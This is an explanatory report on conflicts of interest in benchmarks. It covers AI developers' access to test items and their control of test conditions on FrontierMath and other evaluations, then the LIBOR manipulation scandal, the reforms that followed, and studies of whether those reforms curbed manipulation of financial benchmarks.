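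By September 2026, OpenAI's access to Tier 4 problems mattered less. OpenAI advertised a 98% score on the tier for its GPT-6 Astra model, which corresponds to about one failure among the tier's 43 problems at the time. If the score includes the held-out problems, Astra solved nearly all of them, so OpenAI's access to the others can have added very little to the score.

Access can also affect how a benchmark gets corrected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the whole benchmark and removed another 12, which together make up 42%. A developer that can read the solutions can notice when a wrong one makes its model lose a point, while rivals without access cannot. Testing one developer's models closely can also reveal errors that lower their scores, even if the developer does nothing. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found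 faults in two problems and gave extra credit to five OpenAI models or settings. Those corrections were proper, and there is no public evidence that corrections have favoured OpenAI overall. Epoch AI could check this by publishing how much the June update changed each developer's scores.

### Influence through the test conditions

A developer that runs a test itself can influence the score without owning the benchmark. Even a short-answer test such as FrontierMath involves many choices. In Epoch AI's harness, the model must submit a short Python program that returns the answer. It can run code while it works, but each run may last only 30 seconds and keeps nothing in memory for the next. The model can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message.

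A developer could reasonably allow longer calculations or more tokens, and it could also give the model several attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4, and the model solved 38% of the problems in at least one run. The more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38%, but in a single run. If a developer reported GPT-5.4's score without mentioning the ten attempts, the two models would look equally good.

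Epoch AI shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points by changing only the harness. That is as large as the gap between the two o3 scores, though the effect may differ in size on other benchmarks. ARC Prize used two harnesses to test Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the ARC puzzles, and the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised comes from the more favourable one.

A single standard harness does not fully solve this problem. A developer may have trained its model with particular tools and may know settings that outsiders do not. If an administrator gives every model the same plain harness, the comparison is consistent but may underestimate a model built to work differently. A developer's score may therefore be higher than an independent one because the developer chose generous conditions, because the independent tester failed to bring out what the model can do, or for both reasons.

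Epoch AI's scores for leading models were close to the developers' own on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, but differed by about 15 points for o3 and 21 for o3-mini on FrontierMath, where models can reason at length and run code. This suggests that test conditions matter more than false reporting, but two OpenAI models are a small sample, and the scores compared also came from different model versions or problem sets. To isolate the effect of the harness, an outsider would have to run the same model on the same problems in both its own harness and the developer's.

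The companies that serve a model add another source of error. An open model can score badly because of a fault at an outside hosting company, while anyone testing a closed model usually depends on the developer's own service. Epoch AI had to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because requests through the programming interface kept timing out. Nothing suggests that OpenAI caused the timeouts deliberately, but its service still affected how Epoch AI ran the test.

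Sometimes the developer runs the test and an outside evaluator marks the answers. Epoch AI, for example, marked 16 FrontierMath runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had carried out. Outside marking protects against lenient scoring, but the developer still controls the harness and the computing budget.

### Epoch AI's present rules

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its larger donors and clients. The clients include OpenAI, for work including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind and xAI, which both commissioned model evaluations. Most of Epoch AI's funding comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026.

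Epoch AI's disclosure of its clients may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It does not list the amounts that companies pay, so readers can see that OpenAI is a client, but not how much Epoch AI would lose if OpenAI left. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. Its own policy is to consider editorial independence when choosing clients, but no outside body enforces this.

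Disclosure has not ended OpenAI's advantage on the original FrontierMath benchmark, whose current description still says that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems, which have no known solutions to leak. A program called a verifier checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* offers access to the verifiers for a fee, and Epoch AI commits to granting it uniformly and never exclusively. A developer with a verifier can still check its model's attempts more often than one without, so the fee may put small developers at a disadvantage.

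### Owning the companies that build or host tests

A sponsor's influence usually comes from a contract for particular work, while a shareholder has a lasting interest in the whole company. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and runs leaderboards with private test items, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale AI could in principle let Meta see private items, or write tests that suit Meta's models. It could also learn about any unreleased models that Meta's rivals submitted for testing. There is no public evidence that any of this has raised a Meta score. Showing such an effect would take something like the FrontierMath comparison, with items that neither Scale AI's staff nor Meta had seen.

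Developers also pay for new benchmarks without buying the company that makes them. Anthropic, for instance, commissioned a small benchmark pilot from Epoch AI in 2024. Such funding most directly influences which skills are tested. If a developer pays for a test of the skills it is already working on, that test may exist years before a test of the skills it neglects, even if the administrator writes and scores every item fairly. This would affect which models look advanced without making any single score wrong. The effect would be hard to measure because nobody can say which benchmarks would exist without developers' money.

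Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, confirmed in September 2026, raises a different concern. Hugging Face hosts open models, benchmark datasets and leaderboards, while Nvidia sells AI chips and releases its own models. As the owner, Nvidia could influence which leaderboards visitors see first, set conditions for access to datasets, or learn who is downloading a test. It would not control scores produced by administrators who store their test items elsewhere and run their own evaluation software. The purchase is too recent to tell whether it has affected any scores.

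## What went wrong with LIBOR, and what rules followed?

The banks that helped set LIBOR had a conflict of interest much like that of an AI developer that tests its own models. LIBOR (the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate) was an estimate of the interest rate a large bank would pay to borrow from another bank without putting up security. Lenders and traders wrote it into their contracts, so a company that borrowed at "LIBOR plus 2%" paid 5% when LIBOR was 3%. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the official British inquiry into the scandal, estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to the rate.

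LIBOR dates from the 1980s, when banks that lent jointly to large borrowers wanted a standard way to pass on their funding costs. By 2012 it had grown to 150 daily rates, one for each combination of ten currencies and fifteen loan periods from overnight to one year. Most had few users. In the review's incomplete data on two common types of contract, the three-month dollar rate accounted for 53% of use.

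### How banks set the rate

Each currency had a panel of up to 18 banks. Every working day, each bank stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 am. The rate was hypothetical, so even a bank that had not borrowed that day had to submit one, using its own judgement. Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, collected the quotes for the British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' trade association. It discarded the highest and lowest quotes and averaged the rest (a trimmed mean). The result and each bank's quote were public.

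Suppose sixteen banks quote rates from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01 percentage points, and the calculation drops the four highest and the four lowest. The eight quotes from 3.04% to 3.11% remain, and their mean is 3.075%. If the bank that should quote 3.11% quotes 3.00%, the false quote is dropped as one of the four lowest, but the honest quote of 3.03% is now kept. The remaining quotes run from 3.03% to 3.10%, and their mean falls to 3.065%.

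If LIBOR falls by 0.01 percentage points, the side paying interest at LIBOR on a three-month, $10 billion contract saves $250,000 ($10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼), and the other side loses the same amount. A bank could therefore profit from a false quote even if the calculation discarded it.

Trimming does limit how far one bank can move LIBOR. If the same bank quoted 2.00%, LIBOR would still be 3.065%, because the calculation would discard that quote too. Trimming is less effective when banks collude.

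| Banks that give false quotes | Quotes that remain after trimming | LIBOR | Gain on the $10 billion contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04% to 3.11% | 3.075% | None |
| The bank at 3.11% quotes 3.00% | 3.03% to 3.10% | 3.065% | $250,000 |
| The four banks from 3.08% to 3.11% all quote 3.00% | 3.00% to 3.07% | 3.035% | $1 million |

With a fifth colluding bank, trimming can no longer remove all the false quotes. If the five banks that would have quoted 3.07% to 3.11% all quoted 2.00% instead, one of those quotes would stay in the average and LIBOR would drop to about 2.90%. Quotes that low would be easy to notice, but only if someone was checking.

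### Why banks gave false quotes

Banks submitted some false quotes to benefit their trading positions. A bank's traders might profit from a higher LIBOR one day and a lower one the next, depending on the contracts they held.

Banks also wanted to look creditworthy. A bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals risked signalling that other banks were nervous about lending to it. This was always a reason to quote low, and it was strongest during a financial crisis. Trimming did not weaken this motive, because outsiders could see a bank's quote even if the calculation discarded it. The motive could also distort LIBOR without collusion. If all sixteen banks in the example took 0.05 points off their quotes to protect their reputations, LIBOR would fall by 0.05 points.

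The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, found both motives at Barclays. Derivatives traders at the bank asked for LIBOR quotes that would benefit their positions, and the people who set the quotes took these requests into account. Senior managers also worried about press coverage of the bank's high quotes, and less senior managers then gave instructions to lower them. Barclays had no specific controls on its quotes until December 2009. Staff raised concerns with its compliance department three times, and each time it failed to deal with them effectively.

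In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million, and American authorities imposed a further $360 million. The American penalties were for false reporting and attempted manipulation. A bank can commit both without moving the rate, so the size of the fines doesn't show how wrong LIBOR was.

False quotes became harder to detect as unsecured lending between banks shrank after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. For many currencies and loan periods, there were very few real loans to compare with a quote. Banks had to rely more on judgement while they also had more reason to appear healthy.

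### Why nobody stopped it

The BBA, which ran LIBOR through a subsidiary, was also the lobby group for the banks that submitted quotes. Many people who responded to the review questioned whether it could police its own members. A BBA committee on foreign exchange and money markets was responsible for LIBOR's design and for scrutinising the quotes. The submitting banks had a large role in this oversight, so the people enforcing the standards often worked for the banks that had to meet them.

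The public did not know who sat on the committee or its subcommittees. The BBA did not publish referrals of suspicious quotes or any action against a bank. Nobody routinely checked quotes against real transactions, and banks did not have to keep the trade data needed for such checks.

Submitting quotes and administering LIBOR were also not regulated activities in Britain, so the FSA could pursue Barclays only because its submissions were linked to its other, regulated business. When the review came out, the Treasury minister Greg Clark concluded that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed", according to HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*.

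### The Wheatley Review

The government had asked Martin Wheatley, the FSA's managing director, to lead the review after the Barclays findings. He recommended reforming LIBOR rather than replacing it. So many contracts depended on LIBOR that a sudden replacement could have caused financial instability and lawsuits between the parties. Most of the market participants who responded also wanted to keep some form of the rate.

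Wheatley's ten-point plan took LIBOR away from the BBA. An independent committee would run a tender for a new administrator, and the regulator would supervise both the administrator and the submitting banks. Wheatley decided against a public administrator, arguing that a private one would have more reason to adapt LIBOR to its users' needs and that a public takeover could set a precedent for other financial benchmarks.

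He also wanted banks to base their quotes on real transactions wherever possible. This was impractical for rates with hardly any underlying loans, so he proposed phasing most of them out, which could have cut the number of rates from 150 to 20. He recommended physically separating the staff who submitted quotes from interest-rate derivatives traders.

Another proposal was to delay publication of each bank's quote by three months. A struggling bank would then have less reason to understate its borrowing costs, and traders would find it harder to see whether a rival had helped or hindered them. But outsiders would also have to wait three months to spot a suspicious quote. Wheatley's plan relied on the administrator to check quotes in the meantime.

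HM Treasury announced that the government accepted the recommendations in full. By July 2013 NYSE Euronext, a company that ran stock and derivatives exchanges, had won the tender to replace the BBA, according to CLMR's *IOSCO publishes Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, an article from a research centre at the University of New South Wales. The BBA was a lobby group for banks, and its replacement also had interests of its own. Exchanges earn fees from trading, and about $30 trillion of the contracts that referred to LIBOR were futures and options traded on exchanges.

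### IOSCO's 19 Principles

LIBOR was one of many financial benchmarks with similar weaknesses. In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*, a set of general standards for all of them. The standards cover interest rates, share indices, commodity prices and other figures that determine payments or measure investment performance, but not official statistics such as inflation.

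| Group | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1–5 | Overall responsibility, outside contractors, conflicts of interest, internal controls, oversight |
| Quality of the financial benchmark | 6–10 | Design, sufficient data, order of preference among data sources, explanation of each figure, periodic review |
| Quality of the methodology | 11–15 | Content of the method, changes to it, ending the financial benchmark, code of conduct for submitters, data collection |
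| Accountability | 16–19 | Complaints, audits, records, cooperation with regulators |

The principles are recommendations, and IOSCO expected administrators to apply them in proportion to the size and risks of each financial benchmark. For example, a small administrator without enough staff for separate reporting lines could explain this and describe its other safeguards. Under the principles, every administrator should publish a statement each year on how far it complies.

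### Responsibility and conflicts of interest

An administrator may hire other companies to collect data or do calculations, as the BBA did with Thomson Reuters, but it remains responsible for the whole process. It should set out each contractor's duties in writing and check that the contractor carries them out.

The administrator should also identify its own conflicts of interest, manage or avoid them, and disclose the material ones. IOSCO's measures include separate reporting lines, limits on the exchange of sensitive information, and approval by qualified staff before publication. Nobody who helps determine a rate should earn more because the rate is high or low. The administrator should also disclose conflicts that come from its owners, for instance if an exchange company owns it.

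The administrator of a financial benchmark that depends on submissions should check for errors before publication and for unusual patterns afterwards. It should require submissions every time it calculates the benchmark, so that submitters cannot take part only when it suits them. It also needs a way for whistleblowers to report misconduct.

### The oversight committee

IOSCO expects each administrator to have an oversight function that reviews and challenges its work. This is usually a committee, though the administrator can use another arrangement if it can justify it. The administrator should disclose the committee's terms of reference, how members are selected and removed, and any conflicts of interest they declare. If the administrator's owners or other businesses create a conflict, the oversight body must be independent and include a balanced range of users and submitters to offset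 that conflict.

The committee reviews the financial benchmark's definition and method, scrutinises proposed changes, and approves the procedures for ending the benchmark. It can commission outside reviews and follows up on problems auditors find. Where the benchmark relies on submissions, the committee also oversees the submitters' code of conduct, questions how well the administrator checks the data, and reports suspected misconduct to regulators.

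The committee's independence still has limits. The administrator writes the rules for choosing members, and IOSCO does not give the committee an express right to overrule a rate. The committee Wheatley proposed for LIBOR was stronger in some respects. It would control LIBOR's definition and could impose minor sanctions on banks, such as for repeated operational failures, but would refer more serious breaches to the FSA. It would include people from outside the submitting banks and publish its minutes. Wheatley did not want regulators on the committee because they would be helping to run a system they also had to supervise.

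### The code of conduct for submitters

Administrators should accept data only from submitters that follow a written code of conduct, and submitters should confirm every year that they follow it. The code specifies who may submit, which data they should use, and how managers check and approve each submission. It should also include policies that encourage submitters to provide all relevant data and discourage them from temporarily leaving the panel.

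IOSCO first proposed banning submissions from the "front office", which includes trading and sales staff. During consultation, some respondents objected that small firms could not always separate these roles, and that traders often knew the market best. The final text still discourages front-office submissions but allows them if the administrator is satisfied that the submitter has adequate checks. In that case, the administrator should look for other data to confirm the submission.

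IOSCO did not think these objections justified dropping the restriction altogether, because front-office staff have a stronger incentive to manipulate a rate. The compromise depends heavily on how well the administrator judges a submitter's internal controls. Barclays' compliance department did not stop the misconduct there.

Respondents also warned that strict rules could drive away submitters, most of whom took part voluntarily. A smaller panel could make a rate less representative and can also make manipulation easier, since each quote has more influence on the average. Wheatley had proposed giving regulators the power to compel banks to take part if necessary. IOSCO instead argued that stronger safeguards could make submitters more willing to participate.

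### Why real transactions matter

A bank can invent an opinion about its borrowing costs more easily than it can invent a loan. IOSCO therefore expects each financial benchmark to rest on an active market with observable transactions between independent parties. In general, administrators should use data in this order:

1. the submitters' own transactions in the relevant market or related ones;
2. other transactions in the same market;
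3. other transactions in related markets;
4. firm offers to buy or sell;
5. other market information and expert judgement.

The order is flexible. In a quiet market, a firm offer may be more informative than a single unusual trade, and on some days an administrator may have no suitable transactions. But if the administrator uses judgement, it should briefly explain how much and on what basis. It should also publish, with each figure, details such as the number and price range of the transactions behind it, unless this would delay publication.

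Some respondents complained that IOSCO had assumed, without giving a reason, that transactions made a rate more reliable. Wheatley pointed out that someone might trade at an artificial price to influence a rate, and IOSCO accepted that a market does not rule out manipulation. But IOSCO argued that transactions leave evidence that regulators and users can examine. A manipulator also has to spend money on such trades, though this cost may be small if the contracts that depend on the rate are much larger than the market behind it. IOSCO tells administrators to consider this difference in size when they design a financial benchmark.

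### Audits and complaints

An auditor should periodically check whether the administrator follows its own method and the principles. The auditor may be an employee of the administrator if they are independent, but a serious conflict of interest may call for an outside firm. Wheatley recommended that the banks that submitted rates for LIBOR have internal audits every year and external ones every two to three years.

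Auditors need evidence, so administrators should keep their data, the reasons for their judgements and the names of the people involved for five years. Submitters should keep relevant communications and a record of how much individual traders or trading desks stood to gain or lose from the rate. An investigator could then compare a suspicious quote with the position of the trader who might have asked for it.

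Users can complain about a figure or the method behind it. Staff who had no part in the disputed decision should investigate, and the administrator should tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable time. If the administrator changes a published figure because of a complaint, it must announce the change.

### Changing or ending a financial benchmark

Changing a benchmark's method can move money between the parties to existing contracts, even if the change improves the measurement. Administrators should therefore define in advance what counts as a material change, explain why they propose one, and give users enough notice to comment. They should publish a summary of the comments and their response, except where a commenter has asked for confidentiality. The oversight committee scrutinises the change.

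Administrators should also check from time to time whether the underlying market is still large enough to support the financial benchmark, and they may have to end the benchmark if it is not. IOSCO recommends planning for this early, for example by choosing criteria for a replacement or running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Users should put a fallback in their contracts in case the benchmark ends. This advice later applied to LIBOR itself, which no longer exists in its old form.

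### How the rules became law

In April 2013, it became a specific criminal offence in Britain to make false or misleading statements in the setting of LIBOR. The new Financial Conduct Authority, which took over from the FSA, could prosecute offenders. Wheatley had argued that civil penalties might not deter people who knew they were being dishonest and stood to make a lot of money.

The European Union's 2016 Benchmarks Regulation (*Regulation 2016/1011/EU*) made many of IOSCO's recommendations legally binding. It covers administrators' governance, record-keeping, complaint handling, methods and use of contractors. Article 4, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, requires administrators to keep their work on a financial benchmark operationally separate from any business that could create a conflict of interest.

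The European Commission describes the oversight function under Article 5 as permanent and lets administrators choose between a separate committee and another suitable arrangement. If a financial benchmark uses data from contributors, the EU's term for submitters, the administrator must write a code of conduct that sets out the contributors' responsibilities. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, but later EU amendments do not automatically change the British version.

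### Why the EU narrowed its rules

The original EU regulation applied detailed requirements to administrators of financial benchmarks of every size. *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) removed most of these requirements for smaller benchmarks from 1 January 2026. EU legislators concluded that the burden on their administrators was out of proportion to the regulation's aims of protecting financial stability and preventing economic harm from unreliable figures.

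The full rules now apply mainly to financial benchmarks that the EU classes as "critical" or "significant". A benchmark usually counts as significant if its use in the EU, across all its variants, reaches €50 billion. The full rules also still cover two types of climate-related index and certain commodity prices. The rules on winding down a benchmark still apply to all financial benchmarks.

Administrators have to monitor use of their benchmarks and notify the regulator when it reaches the threshold. If they don't, the regulator can declare that use has reached the threshold and may impose penalties. In exceptional cases, a national regulator can designate a less widely used financial benchmark as significant because of its importance to that country. An EU administrator may volunteer for supervision if use exceeds €20 billion, according to the law firm Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks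 Regulation* (2025).

Denmark's main interbank rate, CIBOR, passed the €50 billion threshold and so remains under supervision, according to FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark*.

Regulators can publish a warning about a significant financial benchmark whose administrator breaks the rules. Supervised firms cannot then use it in new contracts. Firms that already use it in existing contracts should normally replace it within six months or tell their clients that no replacement is available, though regulators can allow temporary use to avoid disrupting the market.

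The threshold measures how much damage an unreliable figure could do, not how easy it is to manipulate. A little-used rate that depends on a few banks' opinions may be easier to distort than a major share index calculated from public prices. The EU sets a much lower threshold for commodity prices based mostly on data from unsupervised companies, because those sources pose a particular risk.

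## Did the rules stop manipulation of financial benchmarks?

Banks seem to have stopped skewing their LIBOR quotes to benefit their own contracts before anyone reformed the rate. The study that best separates the possible causes dates the change to about 2011, when news of the investigations spread. The evidence on the new rules' effects is much weaker, because regulators, prosecutors and administrators all acted within a few years of each other. Most of the research also measures trading costs, which may fall for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

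Any improvement could have several causes. Financial benchmarks got new administrators, codes of conduct and oversight committees. Banks paid large fines and some traders went to prison. Several administrators changed how they calculated their rates. Some reforms, such as the three-month delay in publishing each bank's LIBOR quote, weakened the motive to cheat.

### LIBOR before and after the investigations

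*Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) examined LIBOR quotes from 2001 to 2012. It deliberately left out 2013, when the reforms began. Until then, the BBA ran LIBOR and calculated it in the same way, so the new administrator and code cannot explain any fall in manipulation before 2013.

Banks do not publish how much they would gain from a higher LIBOR, so the researchers estimated it from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise in weeks when LIBOR rose, after allowing for the stock market and the bank's credit risk, the bank probably profited from a higher rate. The researchers calculated this sensitivity over rolling 26-week periods for 12 of the main LIBOR rates, then tested whether it predicted the bank's average quote in the following month. It should not have, because the BBA's rules required banks to report their borrowing costs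 regardless of their own interests.

A bank's estimated exposure to LIBOR predicted its quotes. When the exposure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's quotes were on average 0.07 basis points higher (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). This difference is tiny, but Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose up to €68 million for each basis point that LIBOR moved.

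The researchers found this link in the years up to 2010, when it was stronger at the five banks that regulators later punished most severely than at banks they did not punish. In 2011 and 2012 they did not find it, either overall or in either group. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2011 that regulators were investigating several banks. Barclays was the first to settle, in June 2012, and most of the fines came after that, so the banks were probably reacting to the prospect of punishment.

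Gandhi and colleagues estimate that manipulation added $15.39 billion to the market value of the five most heavily punished banks between 2001 and 2010. Only $4.15 billion of this came from the banks' own quotes, and the rest came from other banks' quotes that happened to move LIBOR in their favour. Total penalties on nine banks approached $9 billion. In hindsight the false quotes were a bad deal for the banks, but when they made them there were no set penalties and discovery was unlikely.

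The study has no comparison group unaffected by the investigations, because every bank that submitted quotes knew about them, so something else that changed around 2011 could have contributed. Share prices are also a rough guide to a bank's exposure, which makes any link harder to detect. The link before 2011 is therefore more convincing, but its absence over the next two years is less convincing. Monthly averages would also miss manipulation by a trader who wanted a high rate on Monday and a low one on Thursday.

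The result covers only quotes that served a bank's trading positions. The researchers also found evidence that banks understated their borrowing costs to look healthy, but only in times of financial distress, and they did not test whether enforcement stopped this. A bank that quoted honestly in a calm year might still have been tempted to understate its costs in the next crisis.

### The 4pm currency fix

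Currency markets never really close, so investors use the WM/Reuters 4pm rate, or "the fix", as a daily closing price. Funds with about $6 trillion in assets follow share indices that depend on it. Dealers rigged the fix even though, unlike LIBOR, it was based on real trades. On 12 June 2013 Bloomberg reported that dealers at major banks were sharing information about clients' orders before the fix and trading on that information. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion in November 2014.

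*Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the FCA, studied five currency pairs between 2012 and 2017, using records from a major dealing platform that identified each trader. To estimate the effect of the Bloomberg report, it compared the three months before the report with the three months after. It also measured trading at the fix relative to trading between noon and 2pm on the same day, so that changes affecting the whole market would largely cancel out.

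After the report, the gap between buying and selling prices at the fix (the spread) narrowed by 10% for the Australian dollar against the US dollar and by 11% for the pound. Spreads would be expected to narrow if collusion had stopped, because dealers who offer prices would need less protection from better-informed rivals, but the researchers did not observe the collusion stopping. Spreads did not narrow for the other three pairs, and for the euro against the US dollar they widened by 9%, though most trading in that pair takes place on another platform.

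As with LIBOR, the improvement came before the main reforms. IOSCO published its principles a month after the Bloomberg report, but firms could hardly have put them into practice within the three months the comparison covers.

In February 2015 the fix's administrator began taking trades from a five-minute period instead of a one-minute period. To simulate attempted manipulation, Evans and colleagues generated random price series, distorted five trades in each, and compared the fix with and without the distortions. The longer period roughly halved the distortions' effect on the fix.

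The FCA's later evaluation describes this as a 100% improvement in robustness. The practical gain was small, because the distortion was less than one basis point even with the one-minute period. The distortion was small because the fix uses medians, which barely move when a few trades have extreme prices. The simulation left out collusion and the sharing of client information, the methods the dealers had actually used. The result shows that the new calculation resists one kind of attack better, but it does not measure how much manipulation fell.

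The longer period also made it harder for honest users to trade at the fix, as many funds try to do. The typical gap between the fix and the average price traders got rose from 1.2 to 7.1 basis points, and for the Australian dollar it rose from 1.1 to 11.6. In the researchers' simulations, lengthening the period only about doubled this gap, so changes in how people traded probably account for much of the rest. Spreads also widened by 6% to 7% in the two pairs where they had narrowed after the Bloomberg report.

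It is less clear whether the fix became a better guide to the day's prices. Evans and colleagues claim in their summary that it did, but their main statistical test showed no change after either event. Until 2014, prices tended to move during the fix and then partly reverse, which was a sign of trouble. This pattern mostly disappeared from 2015, but they do not say whether the end of collusion or the longer period was responsible.

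On the last trading day of the month, when many funds adjust their holdings at once, the fix still differs from the day's average price by much more than on other days. *The Last Look…*, a trade newsletter from The Full FX, compared the five-minute calculation with a 20-minute one over 52 months and found that the longer one would have saved users an average of about $555 per million dollars traded on those month-end days. Large, honest orders can produce such a cost, so better policing would not remove it.

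### Swap rates and precious metals

In April 2015 the FCA brought seven more financial benchmarks under its supervision. Their administrators had to set up oversight committees, keep records and monitor the data they used. *The impact of bringing additional benchmarks into the regulatory and supervisory regime* (Ysusi, Pirrone and Suntheim, 2018) evaluated these rules for the FCA, drawing on interviews with 38 firms and statistical studies of three of the seven benchmarks (the 4pm fix, a swap rate and the silver price).

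The clearest gains came from reforming the ICE Swap Rate, which people use to value contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. A panel of banks used to supply the figures, but since spring 2015 the rate has been based on offers to trade on regulated electronic platforms. *Benchmark Regulation and Market Quality* (2017), another FCA paper, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare trading costs for ten-year dollar swaps with those for swaps of other lengths that the reform had not affected. If costs fall only for the ten-year swaps, a general improvement in the market cannot be the reason.

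Spreads for the ten-year swaps narrowed by 11% to 14%, and the cost of buying and then selling fell by 11%. Ysusi and colleagues estimate total savings of about £46.8 million in the dollar swap market over nine months. They report that the published rate moved 12% to 68% closer to market prices, depending on the period used for the comparison.

But FCA supervision began on the same day as the new calculation, so a comparison group can't separate their effects, as Ysusi and colleagues acknowledge. Binding offers are plausibly harder to fake than a panel's estimates, but the study did not measure attempts at manipulation under either system. The new method also needed an active market, and some rates for less-traded swaps, including those in Swiss francs, disappeared or often went unpublished.

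Research on precious metals has a similar problem. For about a century, a few banks had set London's gold and silver prices in private auctions. The University of Western Australia describes a study by Caminschi and Heaney that found bursts of trading before the public learned the new price, usually right at the start of the auction. Regulators later fined Barclays $44 million over the gold price. In August 2014, an electronic auction replaced the private one for silver. According to the London Bullion Market Association, independent administrators took over the gold, silver, platinum and palladium prices within ten months.

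Aspris, Foley and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a New Fix* that the market took in new information faster under the silver auction, which let participants see orders as they arrived. In *Benchmarks in the spotlight*, Aspris, Foley and O'Neill (2020) used the gradual change in the old auctions to study the effects of the reforms. They found that the reforms narrowed spreads on exchange-traded metal products and let traders buy and sell larger amounts at the quoted prices. They attribute this to timelier and more accurate price information, which would help traders even if nobody had manipulated the old auctions. A new administrator and a more open auction arrived at about the same time, so the gains can't be attributed to independence.

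The reforms may have done some harm in the silver market. Many firms told Ysusi and colleagues that banks no longer let clients change their orders during the auction and had cut back their own trading, partly because they feared that regulators would mistake a changed order for manipulation. On 10 April 2017 the gap between the auction price and the market price grew from 0.008% to 0.8%, and the auction stopped for several minutes. FCA researchers studied 139 silver auctions from that year and found that the auction price generally moved back towards the market price. Their data began after the reforms, so they could not tell whether the reforms had caused imbalances in the auctions.

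### What supervision added

Most of the firms that Ysusi and colleagues interviewed believed the 2015 rules had made the seven financial benchmarks harder to manipulate. They mainly credited the checks on data and the oversight committees. This is the most direct evidence in favour of committees, but it is opinion, and some firms thought the fines or the new calculations had mattered more. Some administrators benefited commercially from the rules, because regulation certified the quality of their service.

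For the 4pm fix, Ysusi and colleagues concluded that the rules on their own "seemed to have had a negligible impact". This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the FCA was assessing its own work and the result was unflattering. But Ysusi and colleagues inferred it from the larger effects of the Bloomberg report and the longer calculation period. Evans and colleagues did not study the start of supervision because they thought it merely put into law changes that fines and supervisors had already brought about. Their figures for the three months after the calculation changed also include about six weeks of FCA supervision.

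The FCA's short summary, *An evaluation of bringing additional benchmarks into the regulatory and supervisory regime*, presents the statistical findings as support for the belief that the rules made manipulation harder. The full evaluation supports only a weaker claim, that the rules and the other changes together made it harder.

Supervision may also have added little because firms were already following similar rules. According to Ysusi and colleagues, administrators, trading platforms and participants all complied with IOSCO's principles by April 2015. The evaluation therefore compares largely voluntary governance with compulsory governance, and can't be used to estimate how much manipulation there would have been with no codes or committees.

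Three administrators estimated that setting up an oversight committee cost between £117,470 and £1.57 million per financial benchmark. Administrators named committees and monitoring as their main ongoing costs but gave no figures.

### Why compliance is weak evidence

IOSCO also checked whether administrators followed its principles. Its 2014 review of LIBOR and the equivalent euro and yen rates found that their administrators had made good progress on most of the principles but needed to do more on the design of the rates and the data underlying them. Such a review can show that an administrator has a conflicts policy, a committee and proper records, but not that banks have stopped giving false quotes.

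An administrator with no recorded breaches may have honest submitters, or it may be failing to catch dishonest ones. A British Bankers' Association (BBA) committee oversaw LIBOR, and Barclays had a compliance department, but neither stopped the misconduct.

Firms may also define their duties too narrowly. In 2015 the FCA reviewed how firms controlled their work on financial benchmarks. Financier Worldwide's *FCA benchmarks review urges FI's to better manage the risks they face* reports that firms had interpreted IOSCO's definition to exclude some of their activities. The FCA's Tracey McDermott called the consistency and speed of their changes "disappointing". This fits poorly with the evaluation's claim that firms were already compliant that April, and suggests that whether firms are judged compliant depends on who is checking.

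A better test would be to check whether quotes still followed the submitters' financial interests, as Gandhi and colleagues did for the earlier years. Banks' LIBOR quotes were still made public after 2013, so researchers could run the same test on the period under the new administrator, but none of the studies described here does so.

### Why the method may matter more than supervision

The economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak studied how to design a financial benchmark when the people who supply its data can profit from distorting it. According to Evans and colleagues' summary of their model, the administrator has to give up some accuracy to make the benchmark harder to manipulate. Manipulation is easier when the underlying market has little trading.

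A simpler example, which is not taken from their model, shows why the amount of trading matters. Suppose a financial benchmark is the average price of all trades in a day, with larger trades counting for more. Honest traders trade a total volume T at the fair price. A manipulator owns contracts of size E that gain value when the average rises, so it buys an extra volume V at a price d above the fair one. The average then rises by:

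V × d / (T + V)

The manipulator loses V × d by overpaying and gains E times the rise in the average. Its profit is:

V × d × [E / (T + V) − 1]

This is positive only if E is larger than T + V, meaning that the manipulator's contracts must be larger than the day's entire trading, including its own false trades. A manipulator with £10 billion of contracts can't profit in a market that trades £50 billion a day. But if honest trades total only £500 million, it could buy another £500 million at an inflated price and gain £10 on its contracts for every £1 it overpaid.

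Submitting a false LIBOR quote cost nothing, so only the risk of punishment could deter banks from doing it. A bank that stood to gain $250,000 from a false quote, with a 1% chance of being caught, would have to expect a fine of more than $25 million before the quote would lose it money on average. A method that makes manipulation expensive can deter banks without relying on the chance of catching them.

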